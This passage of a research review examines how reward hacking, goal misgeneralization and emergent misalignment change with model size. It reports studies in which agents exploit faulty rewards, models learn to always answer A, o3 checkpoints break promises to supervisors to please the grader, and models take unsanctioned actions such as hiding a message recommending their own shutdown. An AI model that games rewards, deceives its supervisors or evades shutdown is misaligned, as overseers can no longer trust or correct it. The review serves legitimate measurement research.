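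In the epidemic simulation, larger agents imposed restrictions earlier, before hospitals showed signs of trouble. This kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low, but caused political harm that the reward did not count. In the insulin task, by contrast, treatment became more expensive as agents grew, but there was no phase transition. Larger agents lowered the risk of dangerously low blood sugar by giving more insulin, and the extra insulin cost more than the hospital visits it prevented.

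The results provide little evidence about whether larger agents are more likely to learn a proxy goal when the reward is correct. With a faulty reward, training pushes every agent towards the proxy, so a more capable agent should be expected to get further. Training does not push agents towards the proxy in this way in goal misgeneralization. The traffic and epidemic results do suggest, however, that an agent's strategy can change abruptly as its network grows.

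### Whether the jumps could be artifacts

Commute time and average speed are continuous measures with no cut-off like the one in exact-match accuracy, so the usual explanation that a jump is an artifact of the metric does not apply directly. The insulin results also show that true return can fall without a jump under this kind of scoring.

Training can still introduce a cut-off, because an agent trained to maximise a reward tends to keep whichever strategy earns more. The invented figures below show the average speed that agents of four sizes could achieve by merging or by staying on the slip road.

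| Relative size | Speed if merging (m/s) | Speed if staying (m/s) | Strategy kept | Speed achieved (m/s) | Average commute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 9.4 | Merge | 10.0 | 60 s |
| 4 | 10.2 | 9.9 | Merge | 10.2 | 58 s |
| 16 | 10.4 | 10.5 | Stay | 10.5 | 95 s |
| 64 | 10.5 | 11.0 | Stay | 11.0 | 94 s |

The advantage of staying rises steadily from −0.6 to −0.3, 0.1 and 0.5. When it passes zero, the strategy flips and the average commute jumps by 37 seconds. This jump would be real for the commuters, and no other way of scoring the commute would remove it. A developer could still have forecast it from the first two sizes by comparing the rewards of the two strategies, if someone had thought of blocking the slip road.

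In this example, speed rises by only 0.3 between the second and third sizes. Pan and colleagues say the proxy reward also increases rapidly at the threshold, which a simple crossing would not produce. Perhaps the smaller agents never found the strategy with the higher proxy reward, or could not carry it out. Standing still seems to take less skill than merging, so the first explanation is more plausible for the traffic agents. A researcher could check by training a small agent to stop on the slip road and then continuing training with the ordinary reward. If the agent kept blocking traffic and received more reward than before, lack of capacity had not kept it from using the strategy.

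When an agent makes the same choice repeatedly, as with ten proxy choices in a row, a change in the probability of each choice can also change its overall strategy. If a waiting car's chance of staying put at each step rises from 95% to 99.9%, its chance of still waiting after 100 independent steps rises from 0.6% to 90%.

The environment can amplify a change in behaviour. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to chop trees that grew back more slowly when fewer were left. As the agent became better at chopping, it cut down every tree in most of its environments, and its reward stayed near zero for a long time. They also measured its affinity for trees on a scale where 0 roughly matches random behaviour and 1 matches chopping as fast as possible. When only one to three trees remained, affinity was well above zero at the time of the collapse and later fell to near zero, after which the trees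 and the reward recovered. The experiment followed one agent through training and did not vary its size, but it shows how a measure of the policy can detect a change before it appears in the return.

A gradual change could look abrupt if agents were trained at too few sizes. Pan and colleagues do not say how many agents they trained at each size, and they give no numerical criterion for a phase transition. A benchmark they built from the traffic and epidemic agents contains 10 to 23 policies per task. If each policy had a different size and the sizes were spread evenly over three orders of magnitude, neighbouring agents would differ by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. These gaps are much smaller than those between the GPT-3 models, so missing sizes probably do not fully explain the abrupt changes. However, one of the researchers labelled each policy acceptable, problematic or ambiguous according to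 its true return, and the benchmark leaves out the ambiguous ones, so it cannot show whether policies with intermediate true returns were rare.

The number of seeds is a bigger concern. Small transformers of the same size can settle on different strategies in separate runs. If these agents can too, one run per size could show a jump when only the odds of each strategy had changed. There is a hint of this in Riverraid, where some of the agents with a shooting penalty exploited a bug that held their plane at the start of the level while the game went on, which earned them a high proxy reward. The task is still classified as having no misalignment, so the result for a whole task can hide what individual agents do.

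For the benchmark, the researchers estimated each traffic agent's true return from only five episodes. An agent that blocks the slip road in 20% of episodes has about a one-in-three chance of never blocking it in those five, so a mixed strategy could easily be mistaken for a pure one.

The smaller and larger traffic agents visibly behave differently, so the abrupt changes in strategy are probably not artifacts of how the researchers scored return. It is unclear whether the underlying preference also changed abruptly, and whether the change would occur at the same model size in another set of runs.

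### Action probabilities where the goals diverge

An agent's network assigns a probability to every available action, so researchers can measure its preference directly at a point where the two goals require different moves. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) did this in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* for a maze agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained. The cheese was always in the top-right 5 × 5 region during training but could be anywhere in the tests. The mazes have no loops, so there is a single shortest path to the cheese and another to the corner. The paths split at the decision square, where the proxy log-odds compare the probability of the first step towards the corner with that of the first step towards the cheese.

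The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of 5,239 mazes that had a decision square and cheese outside the training region. In some of the other mazes it reached neither the cheese nor the corner, so its proxy-pursuit rate was below 28.6%. Mini and colleagues used three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the corner, to predict whether the agent would reach the cheese. Their predictions were 82.4% accurate, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. The log-odds must therefore vary across mazes, and a study of scale should report their distribution along with the average.

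For 100 mazes, the researchers plotted the probabilities of the first step towards the cheese and towards the corner to show the effect of altering the network's internal activity. In another experiment, they replaced the activity of eleven channels that track the cheese with values from a different maze. This changed the most probable action at the decision square in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. This greedy scoring records only whether the most probable action changed, so it does not show how far the probabilities moved.

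These probabilities would help to explain a jump in return by showing whether the log-odds at the decision squares crossed zero gradually as agents grew or changed abruptly between two neighbouring sizes in most runs. Researchers should also record where the agent ends up, since it can change course after one step. The measure is harder to apply in CoinRun, where moving right serves both goals until the agent draws level with the coin.

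The output of the critic, the part of the network that predicts future reward, is not a safe substitute for observing the agent's behaviour. Langosco and colleagues found that their CoinRun critic gave high values to the end of a level and did not discernibly distinguish images with a coin from those without. When they let the agent pass through the end wall, it did so all 114 times it got there, although the critic's value was highest just before the wall. A researcher relying on the critic would have misidentified the agent's proxy as reaching the wall, whereas its behaviour fits moving right.

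Pan and colleagues came closest to comparing action probabilities across agent sizes. They chose a small or medium-sized agent that behaved acceptably as a reference and measured how far other agents' action probabilities differed from its own in the same situations. They then reported how well these distances separated problematic agents from acceptable ones, where 50% is no better than guessing. In the epidemic task, the average distance over an episode scored 59.5%, while the range of distances within an episode scored 88.1%. In the task that rewarded traffic speed, the scores were 55.4% and 71.4%. These results would be expected if problematic agents differed from the reference agent mainly at a few critical moments. But the average did better than the range in the other three tasks, and the epidemic scores come from only 13 agents. The distances also don't show which strategy an agent's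 probabilities favour.

No published study appears to report action probabilities at decision points for agents of different sizes. All 15 maze agents available to Mini and colleagues had 3.5 million parameters and differed in where the cheese was during training. A suitable experiment could take little compute. Standard training in the two cheese environments took Abdel Sadek and colleagues about 40 minutes per agent on one graphics processor, so 20 seeds at each of five sizes would take about 67 hours, and somewhat longer with larger networks. Langosco and colleagues report 30 hours per agent in CoinRun, where the same design would take about 3,000 hours.

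## Language models compared across sizes

Developers often release language models in several sizes, which makes them easier to compare across scale than game-playing agents. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* comes closest to a direct test of goal misgeneralization, with an experiment in which the correct answer to every training question was option A. The experiment covers ten models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

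### A shortcut that earns full reward

The researchers turned GSM8K problems into four-option questions and used reinforcement learning to train each model on 1,266 of them, with the correct answer always at A. They trained a control copy of each model on the same questions with the options shuffled. The reward was correct in both versions, but without shuffling, a model could earn it either by solving the problem or by choosing A. They then tested the models on 135 new questions with shuffled options.

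About a quarter of the test questions have A as their answer, so they are not distinguishing tests, and they blur the scores for the whole test. A model that always chooses A still gets about 25% of the questions right, and a model that solves every problem still chooses A about 25% of the time. Let $a$ be the share of all questions on which a model chooses A, and $u$ the share on which it does so when A is correct. The proxy-pursuit rate on the other three-quarters of the test is then

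$$r=\frac{a-u/4}{3/4}.$$

The table applies this formula to two of the models. For the controls, it uses a range for $u$, from the model's overall accuracy to 100%.

| Model | Correct answer in training | Chooses A | Accuracy | Implied proxy-pursuit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | Shuffled | 33% | 67% | 11–22% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | Always A | 99% | 26% | about 99% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Shuffled | 26% | 82% | 1–7% |
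| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Always A | 94% | 31% | at least 92% |

To compare how quickly models learn the shortcut, the researchers record when in training a model's average A rate on validation questions first reaches 75%. If the model always chooses A when A is correct, a 75% rate means it also chooses A on two-thirds of the distinguishing questions. Splitting those questions evenly between A and the right answer would give a rate of 62.5%, so a model at 75% somewhat prefers A to the right answer.

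Many of the smaller models ended with A rates above 90%, while the larger Qwen models kept high accuracy and low A rates. But the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which is larger than one of those Qwen models, learned the shortcut almost completely. The researchers conclude that scale alone does not determine how susceptible a model is.

There are at least two possible explanations for why the shortcut fades in larger Qwen models. One is that training pushed them less strongly towards A. The training algorithm, GRPO, reinforces an answer only to the extent that it receives more reward than the model's other attempts at the same question, so a model that already solves a problem every time gets no extra reward for switching to A. However, the first stage of training asked for a letter with no written reasoning, so even a capable model may sometimes have had to guess, in which case choosing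 A would have increased its reward.

Alternatively, training may have pushed all the models towards A by the same amount, and the larger ones may have started further from it. Suppose training adds 4 to the log-odds of A against the correct letter. A small model that starts at −2 ends at 2, so its chance of choosing A rises from 12% to 88%. A large model that starts at −7 ends at −3, so its chance rises from 0.1% to only 5%. Judged by how often it chooses A, the large model would seem to have learned much less of the shortcut, although its log-odds shifted by the same amount.

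The researchers report no log-odds, but anyone with the models could measure them. Each model writes out its reasoning before it gives a letter, so the fairest comparison would give every model the same correct reasoning, before and after training, and record the probabilities of A and the correct letter. If the log-odds moved less in larger models, the shortcut really did fade with scale, but if they moved equally at every size, a stronger push toward A or harder questions might bring the shortcut back.

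### Correct reasoning followed by the wrong letter

Some models worked out the right number but still chose A. In one example, a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters correctly calculated that one juice box cost $2 more than another, but answered A, which was $3. The researchers call this reasoning-answer decoupling. They measured it with a language-model judge and with a numeric check that compares the last number in the reasoning with the correct answer.

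| Model | Numeric check, always A | Judge, always A | Judge, shuffled control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 5% | 17% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 29% | 43% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 19% | 66% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 4% | 10% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 2% | 5% | 3% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 3% | 11% | 14% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 6% | 22% | 9% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 16% | 29% | 2% |
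| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 10% | 27% | 31% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 1% | 9% | 4% |

On both measures, decoupling rises and then falls with model size in the Qwen family, rises throughout in the Llama family, and falls in the Gemma family. A study of only one family could therefore report a different trend depending on which family it tested. The rise and fall in Qwen makes sense because decoupling requires a model to solve the problem and then ignore its own solution. The smallest Qwen model often fails to solve the problem, and the largest ones rarely ignore their solutions.

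The measured rate of decoupling for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model is 19% with the numeric check and 66% with the judge. The numeric check probably undercounts, because it misses any correct solution that ends with some other number. But the judge may overcount in weak models, because it classified 31% of answers from the smallest Gemma control as decoupled, although that model had no shortcut to learn.

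Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization requires that the model had the ability to pursue the intended goal. Decoupling helps to show this ability, and so does the effect of further training. Another 200 training steps on shuffled questions reduced decoupling in the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model from 66% to under 1%, according to the judge. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, decoupling fell only from 43% to 25%.

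The shortcut also spread to questions outside mathematics. On 50 questions from MMLU, the smaller of these two models chose A 77% of the time, compared with 27% for its control. After the extra training on shuffled questions, two of its three runs still chose A on about 84% of the MMLU questions.

The researchers separated the effect of an answer's position from that of its content more clearly with a single question about choosing a career, with the options of killing people for money or doing honest work. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model chose killing in 84% of samples when it was option A and in none when it was option B. The 3-billion-parameter model chose it in 26% of samples when it was option A, and most larger models chose it in close to 0%. One question cannot establish a trend, but swapping the options showed that the 1.5-billion-parameter model did not simply prefer the harmful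 answer.

### The 200-billion-parameter threshold

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports a much more abrupt relationship with size, with emergent misalignment occurring consistently only in models with more than 200 billion parameters. Emergent misalignment here isn't goal misgeneralization, because the training examples themselves were bad. But the claim shows how a threshold can come from the rule researchers use to classify models.

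Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned twelve open models, from 4 to 671 billion parameters, on examples of insecure code, and fine-tuned copies on secure code for comparison. They asked each model to complete 240 sentences three times each, and a judge scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. The size of the effect is the secure model's average score minus the insecure model's. They call the effect consistent if it is statistically significant ($p < 0.05$) on both of two random seeds.

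| Model | Parameters | Seed 100 | Seed 200 | Average | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 ($p<0.001$) | 4.42 ($p<0.001$) | 3.74 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 ($p=0.205$) | 2.29 ($p=0.010$) | 1.82 | Partial |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 ($p<0.001$) | 1.21 ($p<0.001$) | 1.12 | Yes |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 ($p=0.051$) | 2.06 ($p<0.001$) | 1.53 | Partial |
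| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 ($p=0.192$) | 1.00 ($p<0.001$) | 0.67 | Partial |

Llama-3.1-70B shifted more on average than Qwen3-235B, but only the Qwen model counts as consistent because the Llama model missed significance by 0.001 on one seed. If that $p$-value had been 0.049, the smallest consistent model would have had 70 billion parameters, lowering the size threshold by about two-thirds. Having more than 200 billion parameters does not guarantee consistency, since DeepSeek-V3.1-Base has 671 billion and was significant on only one seed.

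A $p$-value depends on both the size of a shift and how precisely it was measured. Qwen3-30B-Base shifted by 1.00 on one seed, with $p<0.001$. The Llama model shifted by almost exactly the same amount, but with $p=0.051$. These figures imply a standard error of about 0.5 for the Llama model and no more than 0.3 for the Qwen model. Schreiber and Goldstein excluded code responses from the calculation, which may have left fewer usable responses from some models. More test sentences could therefore have moved the Llama model into the consistent group without any change in its behaviour.

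One table lists seven open models without the effect, while the text counts six. The text leaves out Llama-3.1-8B, which has a result for only one seed and so could not have qualified as consistent. Both counts include Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, although it shifted significantly in the opposite direction on one seed.

The graded result is a correlation of 0.67 between model size and average shift. It includes GPT-4o, whose size Schreiber and Goldstein take from an outside estimate of 200 billion parameters. The published averages give a somewhat higher correlation, about 0.79. A correlation cannot distinguish a gradual increase from a threshold. If the nine models below 200 billion parameters had all shifted by exactly zero and the other four had all shifted by the same nonzero amount, the correlation would be 0.82 with these model sizes.

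Among the nine smaller models, the published averages correlate with size at only about 0.3, which is too weak to distinguish from chance with so few models. Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge that the overall result could come from the two models with the largest shifts, DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o, or from differences between model families. Their evidence is consistent with a gradual rise, a bend or a step as model size increases.

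The threshold also depends on the training data. Fine-tuning twelve models on reckless medical advice made all of them significantly misaligned, including the one with 4 billion parameters. The correlation with size rose to 0.90. Reckless medical advice is closer to the test's questions about harm, so some of these shifts may be little more than the models repeating what they learned in training. The results still rule out 200 billion parameters as a general minimum for misalignment on this test.

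Other work also finds the effect in smaller models. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner and colleagues, 2025) among the studies that induced emergent misalignment across model families and scales, even with a very small change to a model's weights. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work by Chua and colleagues in which medical fine-tuning produced misalignment in about 42% of responses from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and 0–9% of responses from an 8-billion-parameter one. In that family and on that dataset, misalignment began increasing with size far below 200 billion parameters.

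Training length might also explain the differences between sizes. Each model trained for one pass through the same 5,400 code examples, and misalignment usually appeared late, after the model had largely learned to write insecure code. If larger models learn the task in fewer steps, they train for longer after that point. A smaller model might show the same effect with more training.

Schreiber and Goldstein also use significance to decide when it is safe to stop training. They call a checkpoint safe if the difference between the secure and insecure models has a $p$-value of at least 0.05. By this rule, testing with fewer sentences would tend to make more checkpoints look safe. A developer who wants to stop before misalignment begins should instead set the largest acceptable shift and check whether the confidence interval excludes larger shifts.

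### When a judge's cut-off is harmless

A cut-off on the judge's score affected these results much less than the cut-off on the $p$-value did. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the classification using the share of responses that scored below 3 instead of the average score. The two methods agreed for all 23 combinations of model and seed and identified the same two consistent models. The correlation between size and misalignment was slightly stronger with the pass-fail score, at 0.76.

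Cut-offs matter less when few responses score close to them. In a sample of 100 responses, one judge scored 81% of them either 0 or 10, while another did so for 39%. Moving a cut-off from 3 to 5 would change few of the first judge's verdicts. Averaging that judge's scores would also add little information, because the average of scores that are nearly all 0 or 10 is close to a pass rate on a different scale.

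Moving the cut-off can also change every model's rate without changing their order. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* tests for this by recalculating its ranking with all fifteen combinations of three coherence cut-offs and five misalignment cut-offs. The order is most secure when one model has more responses than another below every cut-off, but it can reverse when their scores are distributed differently. For example, if one model has 10% of its responses below 30 and 12% below 50, and another has 8% and 20%, the first looks worse at a cut-off of 30 and the second at 50.

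Rates from different studies may not be comparable, even when model rankings are stable. Vansh Gupta and colleagues (2026) found that misalignment rates shifted substantially when they re-scored the same outputs with different judges or thresholds. A trend across model sizes that combines rates from several studies could therefore reflect differences in scoring.

The benchmark covers eight open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, each fine-tuned on thirteen datasets. It measures eight kinds of misaligned behaviour, and its overall score is the average increase across them. A score of 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result.

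| Model | Parameters | Overall shift |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 14 billion | 0.565 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 billion | 0.306 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 0.236 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 12 billion | 0.220 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 4 billion | 0.217 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | 0.197 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 31 billion | 0.079 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 0.001 |

These scores have a rank correlation of about −0.1 with size. Comparisons within a family are more informative because the models share more of their design and training. The two Gemma 3 models have almost the same score, and the larger Qwen3 model scores slightly lower than the smaller one. These results count against a strong upward trend below 70 billion parameters, but the benchmark includes no models above 200 billion.

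The differences between neighbouring models are also less certain than they look. The researchers ran each combination of model and dataset only once, so their confidence intervals do not include variation between training runs. They suggest that the near-zero result for Qwen3.8-27B may come from its architecture, because their fine-tuning method adjusted attention in only 16 of the model's 64 layers. Ministral's high score may partly reflect lost capability, since its results on ordinary benchmarks fell by nearly seven percentage points.

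The choice of questions can matter more than a judge's cut-off. Fine-tuning on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to the eight open-ended questions used in the first study of emergent misalignment, but it raised the benchmark's score for discrimination by 0.18. The eight questions and the full benchmark ranked the models similarly, with a correlation of 0.88. But they ranked about one in five pairs of training datasets in opposite orders, so a test that is adequate for comparing models can still be poor for comparing training data.

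Even the continuous score requires a choice of scale. The benchmark divides the increase in each behaviour by the room left for it to rise:

$$\Delta=\frac{r_{\text{after}}-r_{\text{before}}}{1-r_{\text{before}}}.$$

An increase from 1% to 10% gives a score of 0.09, and an increase from 60% to 64% gives 0.10. In log-odds, the first increase is 2.4 and the second is 0.17. The score therefore gives relatively little weight to a rare behaviour that becomes much more common, and more weight to deception, which occurred in 46–70% of responses before fine-tuning. Deception accounts for about two-thirds of Gemma-4-31B's overall score.

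### Odds ratios across levels of capability

*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins et al., 2026) avoids this problem by measuring changes in odds. The researchers, most of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, tested 23 language models in 11 simulated workplaces where a model could take an unsanctioned action, such as hiding a message that recommended shutting the model down. They varied 12 features of each setting, such as whether the model's goal conflicted with the company's, and collected 628,653 samples.

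Their statistical model adds up the effects of the features $F_1,\dots,F_{12}$ on the log-odds of an unsanctioned action:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=b+c_1(F_1)+\dots+c_{12}(F_{12}).$$

The intercept $b$ differs for each combination of model and workplace, which separates a model's general tendency to misbehave from its response to each feature. If adding a goal conflict raises the log-odds by 0.69, it doubles the odds. A rise from 1% to 2% roughly doubles the odds, as does a rise from 33% to 50%. Järviniemi and colleagues prefer this scale because a rise from 1% to 5% is a much larger relative change than a rise from 50% to 54%.

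The researchers grouped the models into quarters by capability, measured mainly by the length of tasks each model could complete. The most consistent trend was that goal conflicts had a larger effect on more capable models. The researchers also compared the influence of six features related to strategic behaviour, including goal conflicts and threats of replacement, with that of six other features, and found no clear trend across capability levels.

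The goal-conflict trend may not reflect worse intentions. Its largest effects came from Claude 4.5 models in a setting where the user asked for an email opposing an urgent purchase. These models almost never took the unsanctioned action without a goal conflict, but when there was one, they often asked the user for clarification instead of sending the email, which the judge counted as unsanctioned. An increase from a rate near zero can produce a very large odds ratio, whatever the reason for the behaviour.

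The effects of developer and capability are also hard to separate. All three Meta models are in the least capable quarter, all three Google models are in the next one, and the most capable quarter contains only Anthropic and OpenAI models. Adding irrelevant material to a setting made unsanctioned behaviour more common in Anthropic models and less common in Meta models. A graph of averages by quarter could make this look like an effect of capability, although differences between developers explain it better.

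Raw totals would be even harder to compare, because the researchers took more samples where they expected to learn more. GPT-5 took an unsanctioned action in 678 of 7,557 samples, or 9%. All of these cases came from one workplace, where the model had to flag an incorrect automated decision. The researchers say confusion may explain some failures there. Giving each workplace equal weight reduces GPT-5's rate to less than 3%. Half of the cases for Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older model, came from the same workplace.

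Odds ratios measure how strongly a model responds to a change, not how often it misbehaves. A model could be highly sensitive to goal conflicts and still act against its user only once in a thousand cases. For goal misgeneralization, an odds ratio would measure how much the odds of the proxy action rise when researchers make the proxy more attractive or easier to reach.

### Reward-seeking during a training run

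*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) compares checkpoints of one model instead of models of different sizes. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, examined four checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, before any safety training. They wanted to know whether the model came to pursue whatever its grader (the automated process that scores its work) rewards, at the expense of what its users or developers want.

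Pursuit of the grader's approval is an unusually hard proxy to detect. If the grader always rewards the intended behaviour, this proxy and the intended goal lead to the same actions, so more varied training situations cannot separate them. If the grader is flawed, the model's behaviour may also reflect reward misspecification. To tell the two goals apart, the researchers changed what the model believed about the grader.

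They fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader prefers a feature $f$, such as single quotation marks in code, while another authority prefers the opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. If $R_1$ is the rate at which the first copy uses $f$ and $R_2$ is the rate for the second, the gap in log-odds is

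$$\Delta_f=\ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1}-\ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}.$$

A positive gap means the model favors the grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account on OpenAI's website, defines the gap as $R_1-R_2$ instead. The two definitions differ most when a feature is already very common or very rare.

The researchers tested three features of coding style on 14 sets of tasks. The average gap in favour of the grader tended to rise from the earliest checkpoint to the latest, whether the opposing authority was the user, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. Gaps between pairs of authorities that did not include the grader stayed flat or changed much less. That makes it less likely that later checkpoints simply learned more from the documents, since this should have affected all the pairs. The rise was clear on short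 Python exercises but uncertain on some other tasks.

In a test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to complete its task. The documents stated either that the grader rewards completing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, or the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Breaks promise if grader rewards completion | Breaks promise if grader rewards honesty | Gap in rates | Gap in log-odds |
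|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 4.2 |

Both measures of the gap increased about five- or sixfold. A researcher who used only the documents in which the grader rewards honesty would have seen promise-breaking fall from 24% to 9% and might have concluded that more training made the model more honest. With the other documents, promise-breaking more than doubled. The average of the two rates rose from 32% to 48%, but it also does not show how strongly the late checkpoint's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader.

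A pass-fail verdict would make the change look abrupt. If a checkpoint counted as reward-seeking when it broke its promise in most runs where the grader rewarded completion, the early checkpoint would pass and the late one would fail. With only two checkpoints, even the log-odds cannot show whether the change was gradual. The coding-style results are better for this because they cover four checkpoints, but they are averaged over 14 sets of tasks, which could hide a sudden change in any one set.

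A gap of zero may not mean that a model is neutral. To validate the method, the researchers trained models to please a particular authority and checked whether the gap favoured that authority. It usually did, but a model trained to please users still appeared to favour the grader slightly on three of four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this mainly to weak training and to the original model, which already favoured the grader. If the documents themselves also favour the grader, every checkpoint's gap could be too high. The increase between checkpoints would still be informative if that bias stayed about the same throughout training.

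## When relative likelihood and observed behaviour disagree

Log-odds are informative about a model's goals only if they are related to what the model does. Recent studies of fine-tuned language models show that this relationship can be weak. In one study, log-odds and observed behaviour ranked the same models in opposite orders.

### The case for counting outcomes

If an agent deletes the wrong folder, the owner loses it whether the log-odds favoured deletion by 0.1 or by 10. Someone choosing between two agents wants to know how often each one makes this mistake, and counting the mistakes over realistic tasks measures this directly.

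Many harms are also all-or-nothing. A payment either goes to the wrong account or doesn't, so scoring it as 0 or 1 adds no artificial cut-off, whereas setting a threshold on a judge's score does. If the rate of wrong payments jumps from one model size to the next, the jump is real for customers, even if a smooth change in log-odds explains it.

A count of observed failures also depends on what happens between a decision and the resulting action, which log-odds at that decision don't measure. An agent may notice its mistake and turn back, or a permission check may stop it.

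Likelihoods can also change greatly without much effect on behaviour. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Mohammed Suhail B Nadaf fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on bad examples from four domains, and separately on a matched mixture of harmless ones. The log-probability of a fixed set of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose by 128.2 nats (units of natural logarithm, like the log-odds above) after the bad examples and by 115.2 after the harmless ones. By this measure, the two models looked almost equally worrying, but a judge found misalignment in 27% of the first model's own responses and only 1% of the second's.

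A rise of 115 nats multiplies a probability by about $10^{50}$. An answer can gain that much and still almost never appear, because any particular answer of a few hundred words starts with a tiny probability.

### A margin between two fixed answers

Nadaf nevertheless relies mainly on likelihoods. Emergent misalignment poses the same measurement problem as goal misgeneralization. For each question $q_i$, the test has one answer $a_i^+$ that the judge called misaligned and one answer $a_i^-$ of similar length that it called aligned. The log-probability margin is the average difference over $n$ pairs:

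$$M=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\ln p(a_i^+\mid q_i)-\ln p(a_i^-\mid q_i)\Big].$$

Each log-probability is a sum over all the tokens of the answer, so the margin is a form of proxy log-odds, with a misaligned answer in place of the proxy action and an aligned answer in place of the intended action. The test has 195 answer pairs covering 75 questions. Before fine-tuning, the margin averaged −79.4 nats and ranged from −328 to 133 across pairs.

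Nadaf gives three reasons for preferring the margin to a judged rate. First, the judge, a larger Qwen model, was supposed to score alignment from 0 to 100 but used only about ten values. In one set of 2,100 responses, more than four-fifths scored either 20 or 30. A response counts as misaligned only if it scores below 30, so the rate mostly reflects how often the judge gave a 20 rather than a 30.

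Second, judged rates did not distinguish models trained on insecure code from models trained on the same code presented as teaching material. Third, unlike a judged rate, the margin is differentiable, so a researcher can calculate how a small change in the model's weights would affect it. Before fine-tuning, the judged rate was zero across 400 responses.

The first and third reasons are sound, although averaging the judge's scores would partly solve the first problem. The second assumes there was a difference in behaviour for the judge to miss.

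### Opposite results for insecure and educational code

Betley and colleagues, who first reported emergent misalignment in 2025, found that fine-tuning on insecure code caused it and that presenting the code as material for a security course largely prevented it. Nadaf looked for the same contrast at the very start of training. Let $\theta_0$ be the model's original weights and $u_D$ the direction of the first training step on dataset $D$. The margin for pair $i$ then initially changes at the rate

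$$R_i[D]=\big\langle \nabla M_i(\theta_0),\,u_D\big\rangle .$$

This rate was higher for insecure code than for educational code on 52 of the 75 questions (69%). A difference this consistent would be very unlikely by chance ($p\approx10^{-4}$), but it was small, about 7% of the level that the two datasets shared.

Nadaf then trained models on each dataset and collected 400 free responses from each model. The judged rates had the opposite order.

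| Measure | Insecure code | Educational code |
|---|---|---|
| Average rise in margin after 20 steps | 37.4 nats | 34.5 nats |
| Average rise in margin after 375 steps | 39.5 nats | 35.0 nats |
| Responses judged misaligned after training | 1.8–5.2% | 4.5–8.0% |

The gradient describes the first step, but the margins of the finished models have the same order. The judged rates also describe finished models, so timing does not explain why they disagree with the gradient.

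The judged reversal is weak evidence that educational code is worse. The ranges overlap, and the responses answer only eight questions. No model gave a misaligned response to three of these, and one question dominated every model's results. With 50 responses per question, a model's behaviour on that question could largely determine its overall rate.

The margin covers more questions, but what it measures is less clear. Educational code produced 89% of the rise that insecure code did, so most of the rise does not come from the difference between them. A first step on harmless chat data would have raised the margin faster than one on insecure code, and a step on insecure code with the answers shuffled between prompts would have raised it faster still. Judged by the margin alone, harmless chat data would look more dangerous than insecure code. Nadaf therefore relies on paired differences in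 the margin between datasets rather than on its level.

After training on either dataset, the average margin was still around −40 nats or lower, so the fixed aligned answers remained far more likely than the misaligned ones. The fixed answers also came from models trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice, so a small difference in their likelihood may be weak evidence of how a model trained on code would answer.

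Neither measure shows that the educational model behaves better. Betley and colleagues' result makes the margin's ranking of the models more plausible, but they tested other models, and Schreiber and Goldstein found that insecure code had inconsistent effects on most models below 200 billion parameters. The models here may not differ in behaviour. A better test would collect many free responses to all 75 questions and compare the models' average scores from the judge.

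A coarse judge is good enough when effects are large. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) uses a judge that scores responses from 0 to 9. The judge rated more than 95% of a 7-billion-parameter model's responses as aligned before fine-tuning, and more than 40% as misaligned after fine-tuning on wrong advice. The choice between a rate and a margin matters most when few responses are misaligned, which is also when counts are least precise.

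### Preference scores near zero

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, use a similar score but divide by the length of each answer. If $y$ is an answer of $|y|$ tokens to prompt $x$, its score is the average log-probability per token,

$$q(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\ln P(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),$$

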